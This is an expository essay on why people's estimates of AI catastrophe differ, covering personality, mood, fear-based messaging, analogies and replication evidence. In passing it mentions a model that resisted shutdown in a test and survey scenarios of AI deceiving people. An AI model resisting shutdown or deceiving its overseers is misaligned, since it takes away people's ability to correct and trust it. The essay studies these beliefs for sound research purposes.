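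The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate before the talk was already around 50%. The speaker also helped analyse the results. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they felt this was expected after an hour with the author. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure. The sample of 10 experts is also too small to support any conclusion about experts.

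Still, it would make sense for newcomers to move more even if everyone in the hall was equally open-minded, because a person should update on an argument only once, when they first understand it. Anyone who had read the book had already included its arguments in their estimate, so raising that estimate after the talk would count the same evidence twice. The same goes for the 11 sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who had all spent part of the previous year on the tournament. Some people who seem stubborn in these studies may just have heard the arguments before.

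## Stable traits and general beliefs about danger

People who already know the arguments about AI risk have good reason not to change their minds when they hear them again, but this doesn't explain why their probabilities differed so much in the first place. Personality might explain the difference. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person study stated this idea most sharply in a comment on an effective altruism forum.

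### The personality hypothesis

The commenter picked out two of the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. Neuroticism is proneness to anxiety and other negative emotion, and openness to experience is curiosity and a liking for new ideas. (The others are conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, which is roughly warmth and readiness to cooperate.)

On this hypothesis, neurotic people start out believing that the world is fragile and threatening, and people high in openness are more willing to take strange ideas seriously, even disturbing ones like the end of the world. People high in both traits should therefore give high probabilities of catastrophe. Since personality is mostly stable, eight weeks of argument shouldn't change their estimates much.

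The commenter also suggested why the study's two groups disagreed so much about 2100 and so little about 2030. Forecasters can tie a question about 2030 to recent trends, but nobody can work through all the ways the world might look in 2100. For that question, forecasters fall back on a general sense of how common bizarre and horrible events are, and temperament could strongly influence that sense.

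Some of the institute's results fit this account. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, as we would expect if forecasters differed in their general sense of danger. Other results fit badly. The sceptics in the 22-person study gave estimates not far below the concerned group's for the chance that AI causes a very bad outcome within a thousand years. In 2026, the median superforecaster gave a higher probability of a smaller AI disaster by 2050 than the median expert did. People who simply felt that the world was safe would probably have given low answers to these questions too.

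Nobody seems to have published a direct test that gives forecasters or AI researchers a personality questionnaire and compares their scores with their P(doom). The commenter recalled that effective altruists averaged about 11 for openness on a 1 to 14 scale in a community survey, but was estimating this by eye from the results. Even if the figure is right, it only describes who joins the movement and doesn't show whether its more open members are more worried about AI.

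An informal poll on a rationalist forum rules out at least the crudest version of the hypothesis, that only anxious people worry about AI. One respondent, who used to play poker for a living and enjoyed climbing and scuba diving, reported very low neuroticism and great calm in emergencies, yet described their concern about AI as extremely high compared with the general public's. Only a handful of people answered, so the poll can't show how common such cases are.

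### Surveys of the public

Psychologists have mostly studied how ordinary people's personalities relate to their attitudes to AI. They usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, found that neurotic and lonely people had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, while agreeable people and those at ease with technology had more favourable ones. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports that 402 American adults took the survey in June 2023. They filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire and rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed. Although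 Guingrich and Graziano's title mentions P(doom), these ratings measure worry and attitude, not probability.

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, gave 298 American online workers a 44-item personality questionnaire and 12 questions about how they thought, felt and expected to act towards AI. They had predicted that neurotic people would like AI less, but the correlation was only −0.07, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Agreeableness had the strongest correlation of the five traits, at 0.22. Together, the five traits explained 8% of the variance in attitudes beyond what age and gender explained.

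Talik (2026), in *The mediating role of positive orientation in the relationship between personality traits*, did find a link with neuroticism, but not with agreeableness, among 922 adults surveyed in Poland in December 2023. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (2025) compared British and Arab participants. In both cultures, people higher in neuroticism tended to fear AI more, and those higher in agreeableness tended to view it more favourably. Openness mattered more in the British sample and conscientiousness in the Arab one. Overall, personality had less influence than the researchers expected.

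| Study | Sample | Neuroticism | Openness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | 298 Americans | −0.07 (not significant) | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Talik | 922 Poles | −0.11 | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

*Correlations with a favourable attitude to AI.*

Both studies' results for neuroticism fit a weak negative link, although only one was significant. With 298 people in the smaller survey, the 95% confidence interval around its estimate of −0.07 runs from about −0.18 to 0.04, which includes Talik's −0.11. A survey of that size was likely to miss such a weak link.

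The conflict over agreeableness is harder to dismiss because the intervals don't overlap. They run from about 0.11 to 0.33 in the American sample and from −0.09 to 0.03 in the Polish one. Talik used only two questions per trait, which makes the scores noisy and weakens correlations. But even at the lowest reliability reported for the Polish version of the questionnaire, noise would shrink the American correlation only to about 0.16, so some of the difference must come from the samples, the countries or the questions on the attitude scales.

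Results also differ between samples of students. Among 429 university students of foreign languages, those who were more agreeable, neurotic or open (intellectually curious) were less positive about AI. Among medical students in China, by contrast, more open and agreeable students were more favourable to AI and more tolerant of its faults, while more neurotic students were less tolerant of them. Neuroticism therefore tends to go weakly with more negative views of AI in nearly every sample, while the results for other traits vary a lot between samples.

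The public surveys offer no positive support for the openness half of the hypothesis. If open people took the case for catastrophe more seriously, we might expect them to like AI less, but Stein and colleagues found that they liked it slightly more. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because people can be optimistic about AI and still see a real chance of catastrophe, as many of the AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey did.

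### Fear, gloom and deception

Neuroticism covers several emotions, which may differ in how strongly they relate to attitudes to AI. In a survey of 351 people recruited online, researchers measured fear, anger and sadness separately. All three were associated with more negative attitudes to AI, but sadness had the strongest link, explaining 3.7% of the variance in attitudes on its own (equivalent to a correlation of about 0.19). Among the individual statements about AI, sadness was most closely related to believing that AI will destroy humankind.

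If neuroticism acted as a prior on danger, we would expect it to be linked with fear of AI. The link with sadness fits better with a general gloominess, as does the finding that lonely people think less well of AI. Talik's results also support this explanation. He measured "positive orientation", a blend of self-esteem, optimism and satisfaction with life, which correlated slightly more strongly with AI attitudes (0.15) than any of the Big Five did. Once he took it into account, the coefficient for neuroticism fell from −0.35 to −0.17 and was no longer significant. Neuroticism may still have a small effect of its own, since the coefficient only halved, although Talik concludes that positive orientation completely accounts for the link.

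Another survey, of 325 people, comes closer to measuring P(doom) because participants estimated probabilities. Researchers gave them scenarios, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 work, in which an AI's intelligence leads it to deceive people. They then compared the answers with participants' levels of the "Dark Triad" of antisocial traits, which are Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), psychopathy and narcissism. Among participants who said they knew something about machine learning, these traits were related to how risky they judged AGI to be. Machiavellianism and psychopathy also predicted how people saw the risks of present-day AI, even after the researchers accounted for the Big Five.

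This suggests that studies of personality and AI risk may miss something if they look only at anxiety. But the result for AGI comes from a subgroup, where chance findings are more common. Stein and colleagues also found that adding the Dark Triad to the Big Five explained less than an additional 1% of the variance in general AI attitudes.

### How large a gap could a trait produce?

None of these correlations tells us directly how much personality could change a forecast, but we can get a rough idea by borrowing them. Suppose a trait has a correlation of r with people's log-odds of catastrophe. Two people whose scores on the trait differ by d standard deviations will then differ in log-odds, on average, by:

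$$\Delta = r \times \sigma \times d$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of log-odds across people, which is a measure of how widely opinion varies.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for estimating σ. In one of its American surveys, of 185 people, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century from any cause was 5%, and 73.5% of people said 1% or more. If the log-odds of these estimates follow a normal distribution, the two figures imply that σ is about 2.6. The mean estimate under that distribution would be about 18%, reasonably close to the survey's 20.1%. AI researchers seem to vary about as much. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median was 5% and only about one in twenty gave more than 70%, which implies a σ of 2.3.

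The sceptical and concerned groups in the 22-person study ended with odds that differed by a factor of 208, or 5.3 in natural log-odds. The table uses a σ of 2.6.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Trait gap needed for a 208-fold difference in odds | Difference in odds from a gap of 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 20.5 standard deviations | 1.7-fold |
| 0.2 | 4% | 10.3 standard deviations | 2.8-fold |
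| 0.3 | 9% | 6.8 standard deviations | 4.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4.1 standard deviations | 13-fold |

With a correlation of 0.2, the typical concerned participant would have to be about five standard deviations above average in neuroticism, and the typical sceptic five below. Fewer than one person in three million is that far above average. Even if all five traits together explained 8% of the variance in log-odds, as they did for attitudes in Stein and colleagues' sample, the groups would need to be more than seven standard deviations apart on the best combination of traits.

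A more realistic gap is two standard deviations, the difference between someone more neurotic than about 84% of people and someone more neurotic than only 16%. It would multiply the odds by 2.8, raising an estimate from 0.12% to 0.34%, or from 20% to 41%. That matters to anyone deciding whether to trust their own estimate, but it is only about a fifth of the distance between the two groups in log-odds.

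The calculation could understate how much of the gap the trait explains, because it uses correlations with attitudes rather than probabilities. The commenter argued that personality should matter most for abstract questions about the far future, and no survey in the table included such questions. Noisy questionnaires also make correlations look weaker than they are. But if the groups were two standard deviations apart, the correlation would have to be about 1 to produce the whole gap, meaning that the trait alone would determine everyone's P(doom).

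The study's organisers chose people for their forecasts rather than their personalities, so the calculation can also be run in reverse, from the gap in forecasts to the expected gap in neuroticism. At a correlation of 0.2, groups that far apart in log-odds should differ in neuroticism by about 0.4 standard deviations. With only 11 people in each group, chance alone would often produce a difference that large. The organisers would have needed around 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. So even if they had handed out personality questionnaires, as the commenter suggested, the results would probably have been inconclusive.

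### Belief in a dangerous world

Psychologists study beliefs about the world separately from traits, because even a calm person can believe that the world is dangerous. Jeremy Clifton uses the term "primal world beliefs" for people's most general beliefs about what the world is like, including whether it is safe or dangerous. A belief about how dangerous the world is comes much closer to a prior than neuroticism does, because it is a claim about how often bad things happen, and a person could use it directly to judge a risk when they have little other evidence.

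There is some evidence that people carry a general belief of this kind from one subject to another. *Searching for General Model of Conspiracy Theories* cites work by Hart and Graether, who found that people with stronger beliefs in conspiracy theories tended to see the world as more dangerous. Talik's review of earlier research lists belief in a dangerous world and optimism about technology among the influences on people's concerns about AI. That research concerned privacy, misuse and security rather than extinction.

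People who worry about one harm from AI also tend to worry about others. The research and education group Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns. Every pair had a positive correlation, with an average of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about 50% of the variance. These two results are nearly equivalent, although Clearer Thinking presents them as different tests, because 16 questions with that average correlation will almost automatically produce a factor of about that size. Because every question was about AI, the factor could reflect a dislike of AI, a sense that the world is dangerous, or a habit of choosing high numbers on surveys.

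General beliefs could lower a person's estimate of AI risk as easily as raise it. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* examines the tendency to be overly optimistic about AI's benefits and neglect its dangers. The study of 543 people also looked at internal locus of control, the sense of being in charge of one's own life. In the British and Arab samples, people with a stronger sense of control were also more accepting of AI. People who are used to solving their own problems may well assume that humanity will solve the problems AI creates.

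It is hard to call this a bias without knowing the true risk. The same difficulty applies to explaining away a high P(doom) as a symptom of neuroticism. Pessimism aversion also overlapped strongly with answers to simple questions about whether people liked or feared AI, so the scale may mostly identify people who like it.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) studied more specific beliefs, about the end of the world. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third believed that the world would end in their lifetime.

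Their questionnaire measures five dimensions of such beliefs:

- how soon the end will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether a god or other supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the person has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological risks included unregulated AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget.

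In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, people who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, rated the risks as more severe. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures, while those who felt some personal control over the end were more willing. People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action. Billet told the broadcaster DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards and believe their own actions matter may find it easier to live with threats that distress others.

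These patterns held when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. The control for neuroticism matters most for the personality hypothesis. Two equally anxious people can still see global risks differently because they believe different things about how the world will end, so what someone learned in church or from a climate documentary may affect their view of risk separately from their temperament.

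The researchers randomised which risk people read about, but they couldn't randomise what people believed about the apocalypse, so they can't tell whether those beliefs changed how people saw the risks. Reading about AI could instead have led some people to believe that the end is near. The questions also overlap, since saying that humans will soon destroy the world is almost the same as saying that global risks are severe. And because the researchers split participants across five categories, only around 280 answered questions about technology.

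"The end of the world" may not mean extinction, either. A third of Billet and White's participants expected to see it, but the median American in Coleman and colleagues' survey gave extinction this century only a 5% chance. Coleman and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 3.1% of people expected humanity to go extinct within 100 years, and note that many religious traditions describe an upheaval which humanity survives. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims, who were the most likely to expect a divine cause, also tended to see the end as a step towards something better, so it would be a mistake to treat their belief as a high P(doom).

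### Political outlook and trust

Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 Americans about the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. Political orientation did not correlate significantly with their fear of it or with their attitude to AI in general, but 56% of participants leaned left, and a sample this small could easily miss a weak link. More religious participants expected somewhat worse consequences (a correlation of 0.21).

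Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, studied attitudes to ChatGPT among 472 people in Serbia. They measured right-wing authoritarianism, which is a preference for order, tradition and obedience to authority, and social dominance orientation, which is a preference for hierarchy between groups. Higher scores on these went with more negative attitudes to ChatGPT among men and more positive ones among women. If that holds up elsewhere, a survey that pooled men and women might show no effect of ideology even where it mattered to both. But ChatGPT is a familiar product, and people's views of it may have little to do with their views on whether AI could cause human extinction.

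Findings on trust are more consistent. Stein and colleagues measured conspiracy mentality, a general suspicion that governments and secret organisations hide what is really going on. It correlated with favourable attitudes to AI at −0.22, as strongly as agreeableness did but in the opposite direction, and it improved their predictions even after they had included the Big Five and the Dark Triad. Earlier work by Schepman and Rodway, cited by Coelho and colleagues, found that people who generally trust others are more positive about AI and people who distrust corporations are more negative.

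Trust could plausibly affect a person's P(doom), since the probability of catastrophe depends partly on whether AI companies will be careful and whether governments will step in if they aren't. Several concerned participants in the 22-person study lowered their estimates after seeing governments respond to AI. But an expert may distrust a company because of how it has behaved, and a questionnaire can't easily separate that kind of distrust from a suspicious temperament.

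### Does personality cause the belief?

All these surveys measured personality and opinions at about the same time, so they can't show which came first. Worry about AI could itself make people anxious. One of the items that Stein and colleagues used to measure neuroticism is about whether the person can be tense, and someone who expects AI to kill their children may well say yes. Neuroticism is fairly stable over a lifetime, which limits how much worry about AI could raise it, but even a small effect could produce a correlation of 0.1.

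A third factor could also explain the link between neuroticism and negative views of AI. Loneliness or a recent job loss, for example, might increase both for reasons unrelated to a prior belief about danger. People's mood on the day they answer may matter too.

The measures also differ greatly from P(doom). Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.30 between having a favourable attitude to AI and fearing the singularity. Attitudes therefore account for only about 9% of the variation in that fear, and the fear is not itself a probability. A trait may predict whether people like chatbots without predicting whether they think AI will cause an extinction, or the reverse.

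Experts' views are also harder to explain because experts choose their field. Suppose openness makes people more likely to join a movement like effective altruism, where they meet many arguments for AI risk and find them convincing. Openness would then help explain who becomes a concerned expert, even if it had no effect on how anyone weighs the evidence. The link might not show up within the field, because if nearly all alignment researchers are very open, the small differences between them can't explain much. A study comparing concerned researchers with superforecasters might find a large difference in openness and still not show whether personality, the arguments or their peers explain the difference in concern.

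A better test would measure people's personalities before they have read much about AI, then give them all the same arguments and record their probability estimates before and after. If the commenter is right, neurotic and open people should start with higher estimates or change them more, and the effect should be larger for forecasts about 2100 than for forecasts about next year. Researchers would need about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. The 2022 tournament, with 169 forecasters, was nearly big enough.

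## Passing emotion and emotional messages

Personality changes slowly, but feelings can change within an hour. Someone answering a survey on AI risk may have slept badly or just read a frightening article. Psychologists call an emotion incidental if its cause has nothing to do with the question, such as anxiety left over from a bad night. They call it integral if it comes from the subject of the question, such as anxiety about a model that resisted shutdown in a test.

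### How a feeling becomes a number

Nobody can look up the probability of an AI catastrophe, so people may judge it quickly by how the idea makes them feel. Someone who feels dread when picturing a world run by machines may take that dread as a sign that the danger is large. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a sense that something is good or bad. People don't always know where a feeling came from, so dread left over from an unrelated argument can also influence their judgement of AI risk.

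Feelings can also change what comes to mind. A frightened person may find it easier to think of ways things could go wrong, and people tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily remember or imagine examples of it (the availability heuristic). Since no AI catastrophe has happened yet, people may have to draw on a vivid film or a detailed scenario instead of a memory.

Emotions also affect how controllable a situation seems. Frightened people usually feel uncertain and helpless, while angry people feel certain and able to act. The appraisal-tendency framework, developed by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, therefore predicts that fear raises estimates of risk and anger lowers them, though both are unpleasant. A person's P(doom) depends heavily on whether they think people could stop a dangerous system, so someone angry at AI companies might give a lower figure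 than someone afraid of them, even if they agree on the facts.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that emotion influences how both the public and scientists judge risk, and that the public is not irrational. If an alarming test result frightens a researcher, the fear is a reasonable response to evidence. But treating the fear as further evidence would count the same result twice. Suppose someone who puts a risk at 5% sees a result with a likelihood ratio of 3, which should raise their estimate to about 14%. If they then treat their fear as a second piece of evidence of the same strength, they will end up at about 32%.

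### Experiments on mood, fear and anger

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper-style report of a tragic death and then estimate how often various misfortunes happen. The report raised people's estimates for many risks, but it didn't raise them more for risks that resembled the story. If readers had treated the report as information, a death from leukaemia should have affected their estimates for cancer more than their estimates for fires. The general increase suggests that a bad mood made the world seem more dangerous. A happy story lowered estimates by a similar amount.

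Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, showed that different negative emotions affect judgements of risk differently. In three experiments they compared people who were generally prone to fear or to anger, and in a fourth they induced the emotions. Fearful people were pessimistic about risks and made cautious choices, while angry people were optimistic and took more chances. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. People's sense of control helped to explain the difference statistically, as Lerner and Keltner's theory predicted.

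*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first three experiments with 780 Americans. The predicted pattern appeared for optimism overall and for positive and ambiguous events, but not for negative events or for willingness to take risks. The results for hope, which the study added, didn't match the theory's predictions either. Chambers (2024), in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, recommended the study after peer review and described the evidence as mixed.

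This is a serious gap for AI risk, because a catastrophe is a negative event. The replication also left out the fourth experiment, so it tested people's general tendencies and not passing emotions. A study carried out after the attacks of September 11, 2001 provides better evidence on passing emotions. Researchers induced fear or anger in some of a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and anger lowered them, even for everyday dangers such as catching flu.

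Incidental emotion could therefore change the probability someone gives on a particular day, but it is a poor explanation for disagreements that last for years. Forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person study hardly moved over eight weeks, though participants' moods presumably varied. In a large survey, respondents' moods should also mostly cancel out, unless the same recent news has frightened everyone. If that news was about AI, some of the change in their estimates may be justified.

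### The affect heuristic in replication

People tend to think that risky technologies have few benefits and that useful ones carry little risk, yet the dangerous technologies that survive are usually the useful ones. Melissa Finucane and colleagues proposed in 2000 that people judge both risks and benefits by one overall feeling about the technology. When they gave people information about only one of the two, judgements of the other moved in the opposite direction.

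*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read texts that presented either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and rated everything again. The original finding mostly held up. People who read that the benefits were high, for example, lowered their risk ratings, but reading that the benefits were low did not make the technologies seem riskier.

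Finucane's explanation is less well supported than her result. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment showed that feelings caused the result, and that people may have been drawing inferences instead. Someone who reads that a power source rarely causes accidents might conclude that competent engineers designed it, and that it probably works well too. In the American half of the sample, the link between risk and benefit did seem to depend on people's mood, but the researchers measured mood rather than inducing it.

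Another well-known finding about emotion and probability has weaker support. In the original study, people preferred a kiss from a film star to cash when the chance of getting either was tiny, but preferred the cash when either was certain. Psychologists concluded that people pay less attention to probability when an outcome stirs strong feelings. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication attempt, by the large Many Labs 2 project, which found a very small effect in the opposite direction. The finding is therefore not good enough evidence to claim that people who dread extinction cannot tell a 1% chance from a 20% chance.

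### Frightening messages about AI

An Oxford master's student, Johanna, made the most direct comparison of emotional messages about AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

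The fearful article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, and the hopeful one raised them the least. Among people who read the fearful article, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The groups differed in the same way when Johanna asked how likely an existential catastrophe was within five and ten years.

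If opinions follow a normal distribution and the article didn't change how widely they vary, the rise from 2% to 9% implies that the average moved by about 0.7 standard deviations. The American public's estimates of the chance of extinction have a standard deviation of roughly 2.6 in log-odds, so an equivalent shift would multiply the odds by about six and take someone from 5% to 25%. This is a rough conversion from a rating scale. It also measures the effect of the whole article, including its arguments, on people who may never have read about the subject.

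It is hard to say how much of that effect came from emotion. The hopeful article included extra reasons to expect that people would manage the risk, so its readers had grounds to worry less. Johanna found that reported fear was the main statistical link between the articles and the risk ratings, but she asked about emotions after people finished reading, and someone who found the argument convincing would probably also feel afraid. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

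All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant differences between them. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, partly because they found it more credible and had more faith in regulation. But the fearful article did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as misinformation, which people rated as more likely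 than existential harm throughout.

The capability question was how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. A higher answer could mean that someone now thinks a catastrophe is more likely, or only that AI is more powerful than they had realised. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question was ambiguous and later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years. But the effects on likelihood they report in the main article are for immediate harms, so it is unclear how much the headlines would change anyone's P(doom).

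Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. The researchers also randomly showed each person pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or menacing film AIs such as the Terminator, or no pictures. They then measured support for developing and funding AI and opposition to banning it, but did not ask about probability or worry.

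The frightening pictures had no significant effect by themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw them with the frightening sentence and highest (2.70) among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful sentence. People may have needed some text to know what to conclude from the pictures.

Longer messages had larger effects in a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans. Participants read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on the benefits of AI, one on its dangers, or only a short definition. The negative article covered harms such as surveillance and damage to education. The table compares the negative article's effects with those of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk and Bingaman and colleagues' frightening sentence.

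| Experiment | What people rated | Scale | Change from control | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, study 1 | AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | 7.0% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, study 3 | The same | 1–5 | +0.25 | 6.3% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, study 3 | The same | 1–10 | +0.31 (not significant after correction for multiple tests) | 3.4% |
| Bingaman and colleagues | Support for AI | 0–4 | −0.09 (not significant) | 2.3% |
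| Mock news articles, 2024 | How positive AI's effects will be | 1–7 | −0.80 | 13.3% |
| Mock news articles, 2024 | Support for developing AI | 1–7 | −0.67 | 11.2% |
| Mock news articles, 2024 | Support for federal regulation | 1–7 | +0.21 | 3.5% |

In the 2024 experiment, the negative article changed beliefs about AI's effects twice as much as the positive one. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but couldn't apply the same test to the control group. This may have left more attentive people in the article groups and made the effects look larger. The positive article didn't reduce support for regulation. By contrast, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which good news about AI's environmental impact reduced support for regulation.

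All these experiments measured people's views soon after they saw the message, and none reports a later follow-up. Bingaman and colleagues call for research on how long such effects last. The survey at Nate Soares' Harvard talk has the same problem. Kestin and Soares report that the median probability rose from 50% to 70%, and that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). They interpret this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But a gripping talk could also leave people more worried and more certain for a while, and only a second survey weeks later could show whether the change lasted.

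The participants were also mostly members of the public. Field did randomly assign AI experts to read different passages, including one he chose as vivid and emotionally resonant, but the passages also made different arguments.

### Hope, excitement and the avoidance of death

Emotion can also make people underestimate a danger. Wishful thinking, which means believing something is more likely because one wants it to be true, could explain low estimates of AI risk, but psychologists have found it hard to demonstrate in the probabilities people give. In one classic experiment, people guess whether the next card from a deck will be marked, and they guess "marked" more often if a marked card would win them money. But someone can make a hopeful guess and still know the odds. When Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu asked for probabilities in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), they mostly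 failed to find that people inflated the chances of outcomes they wanted.

People seem more hopeful about their own future with AI than about everyone else's. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that 43% of people in Clearer Thinking's survey were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. This could be wishful thinking, but it could also be a sensible view of harms such as political misinformation, which can damage a country without much harm to most individuals.

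An effect of excitement has better experimental support. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, people who read about a technology's benefits rated its risks lower. An engineer who spends all day on what AI could do for medicine may make the same inference. It would be a particularly bad inference about AI, because the abilities that would make a system useful could also make it dangerous. The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought a catastrophe more likely if progress is rapid than if it is slow, although rapid progress would presumably bring larger benefits too. Many optimists in AI Impacts' 2023 survey also saw a real chance of disaster, so enthusiasm doesn't stop everyone from recognizing the risk.

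Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest that people also give low estimates because they avoid thinking about death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing worldview and reject whatever threatens it. On this account, most people will dismiss the message that "everyone will die". The paper adds that members of the AI safety community may be unusually able to engage with such messages, in which case tolerance for thoughts of death would help determine who enters the field. It doesn't test this idea.

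In the paper's test of messages on 1,063 people, messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while those about jobs and children had the most. But people may fail to act on a warning of extinction because they think extinction is unlikely or beyond their control. Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain why warnings of catastrophe raised people's ratings of the risk in the experiments by Johanna and by Hoes and Gilardi. Terror management theory has also had replication problems. In the Many Labs 4 project, psychologists at many universities failed to reproduce a classic finding that Americans became more defensive of their country after thinking about their own death.

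### Whether sadness makes people more accurate

If sadness improved people's judgement, the link between sadness and believing that AI will destroy humankind would be a reason to take that belief more seriously. Depressive realism, the idea that mildly depressed people see the world more accurately, goes back to experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button, saw whether a light came on, and judged how much control they had over the light. Depressed students judged their control fairly accurately, while the others tended to overestimate it when the light came on often or won them money.

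Later research has given the idea little support. In 2012 Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies and found that depressed people were only very slightly more accurate, and that both groups were too optimistic on average. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the button task with an online sample and a group of students. In the online sample, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more, the opposite of the original result. Among the students, depression made little difference.

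Even a successful replication would be weak evidence that sad people judge the risk of AI catastrophe more accurately, because judging how much control you have over a light is very different from forecasting the next century. Someone who always expects the worst will look perceptive whenever the worst happens. To show that sad people are better forecasters, researchers would need to compare their Brier scores with other people's over many questions, including plenty where things turned out well.

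## How an analogy becomes a probability

The analogies people use to think about AI last longer than moods, which pass too quickly to explain why two people can disagree about AI for years. Someone who pictures AI as a new kind of software and someone who pictures it as a new species can start from very different probabilities of catastrophe, even if both are calm, well read and honest about the evidence.

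### From a known case to a number

In her structure-mapping theory of 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that people draw an analogy by matching the parts of one thing to the parts of another and looking for relations that hold in both. If they compare an atom to the solar system, they match the nucleus to the sun and the electrons to the planets. They then carry over the idea that small objects circle a large one because it attracts them, but not that the sun is yellow. Gentner argued that people prefer to carry over relations that are connected to each other, especially causes and their effects, and tend to ignore isolated facts.

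Someone reasoning this way about AI might recall what happened to the Neanderthals when modern humans spread into their territory, and match modern humans to AI and Neanderthals to us. They then carry over the causal story, in which the more capable group takes the land and food that the other group needs, and the outcome. If the less capable group usually died out in such cases, they expect extinction, and the more such cases there are, the surer they can be.

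People can go wrong as soon as they try to recall an analogy. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people found it unaided. About 30% found it just after reading a story about an army that split up to attack a fortress along several roads, and about three quarters did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Many people therefore remembered a useful analogy but didn't use it, probably because an army looks nothing like a tumour. A chatbot that writes fluent English may likewise remind people of a person or a film robot more readily than of a power grid, regardless of which comparison is the better guide to its risks.

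Two people can also recall the same case and match it to AI differently. Someone who compares AI to nuclear technology may have in mind a bomb, a reactor or an arms race, and each involves different causes and effects.

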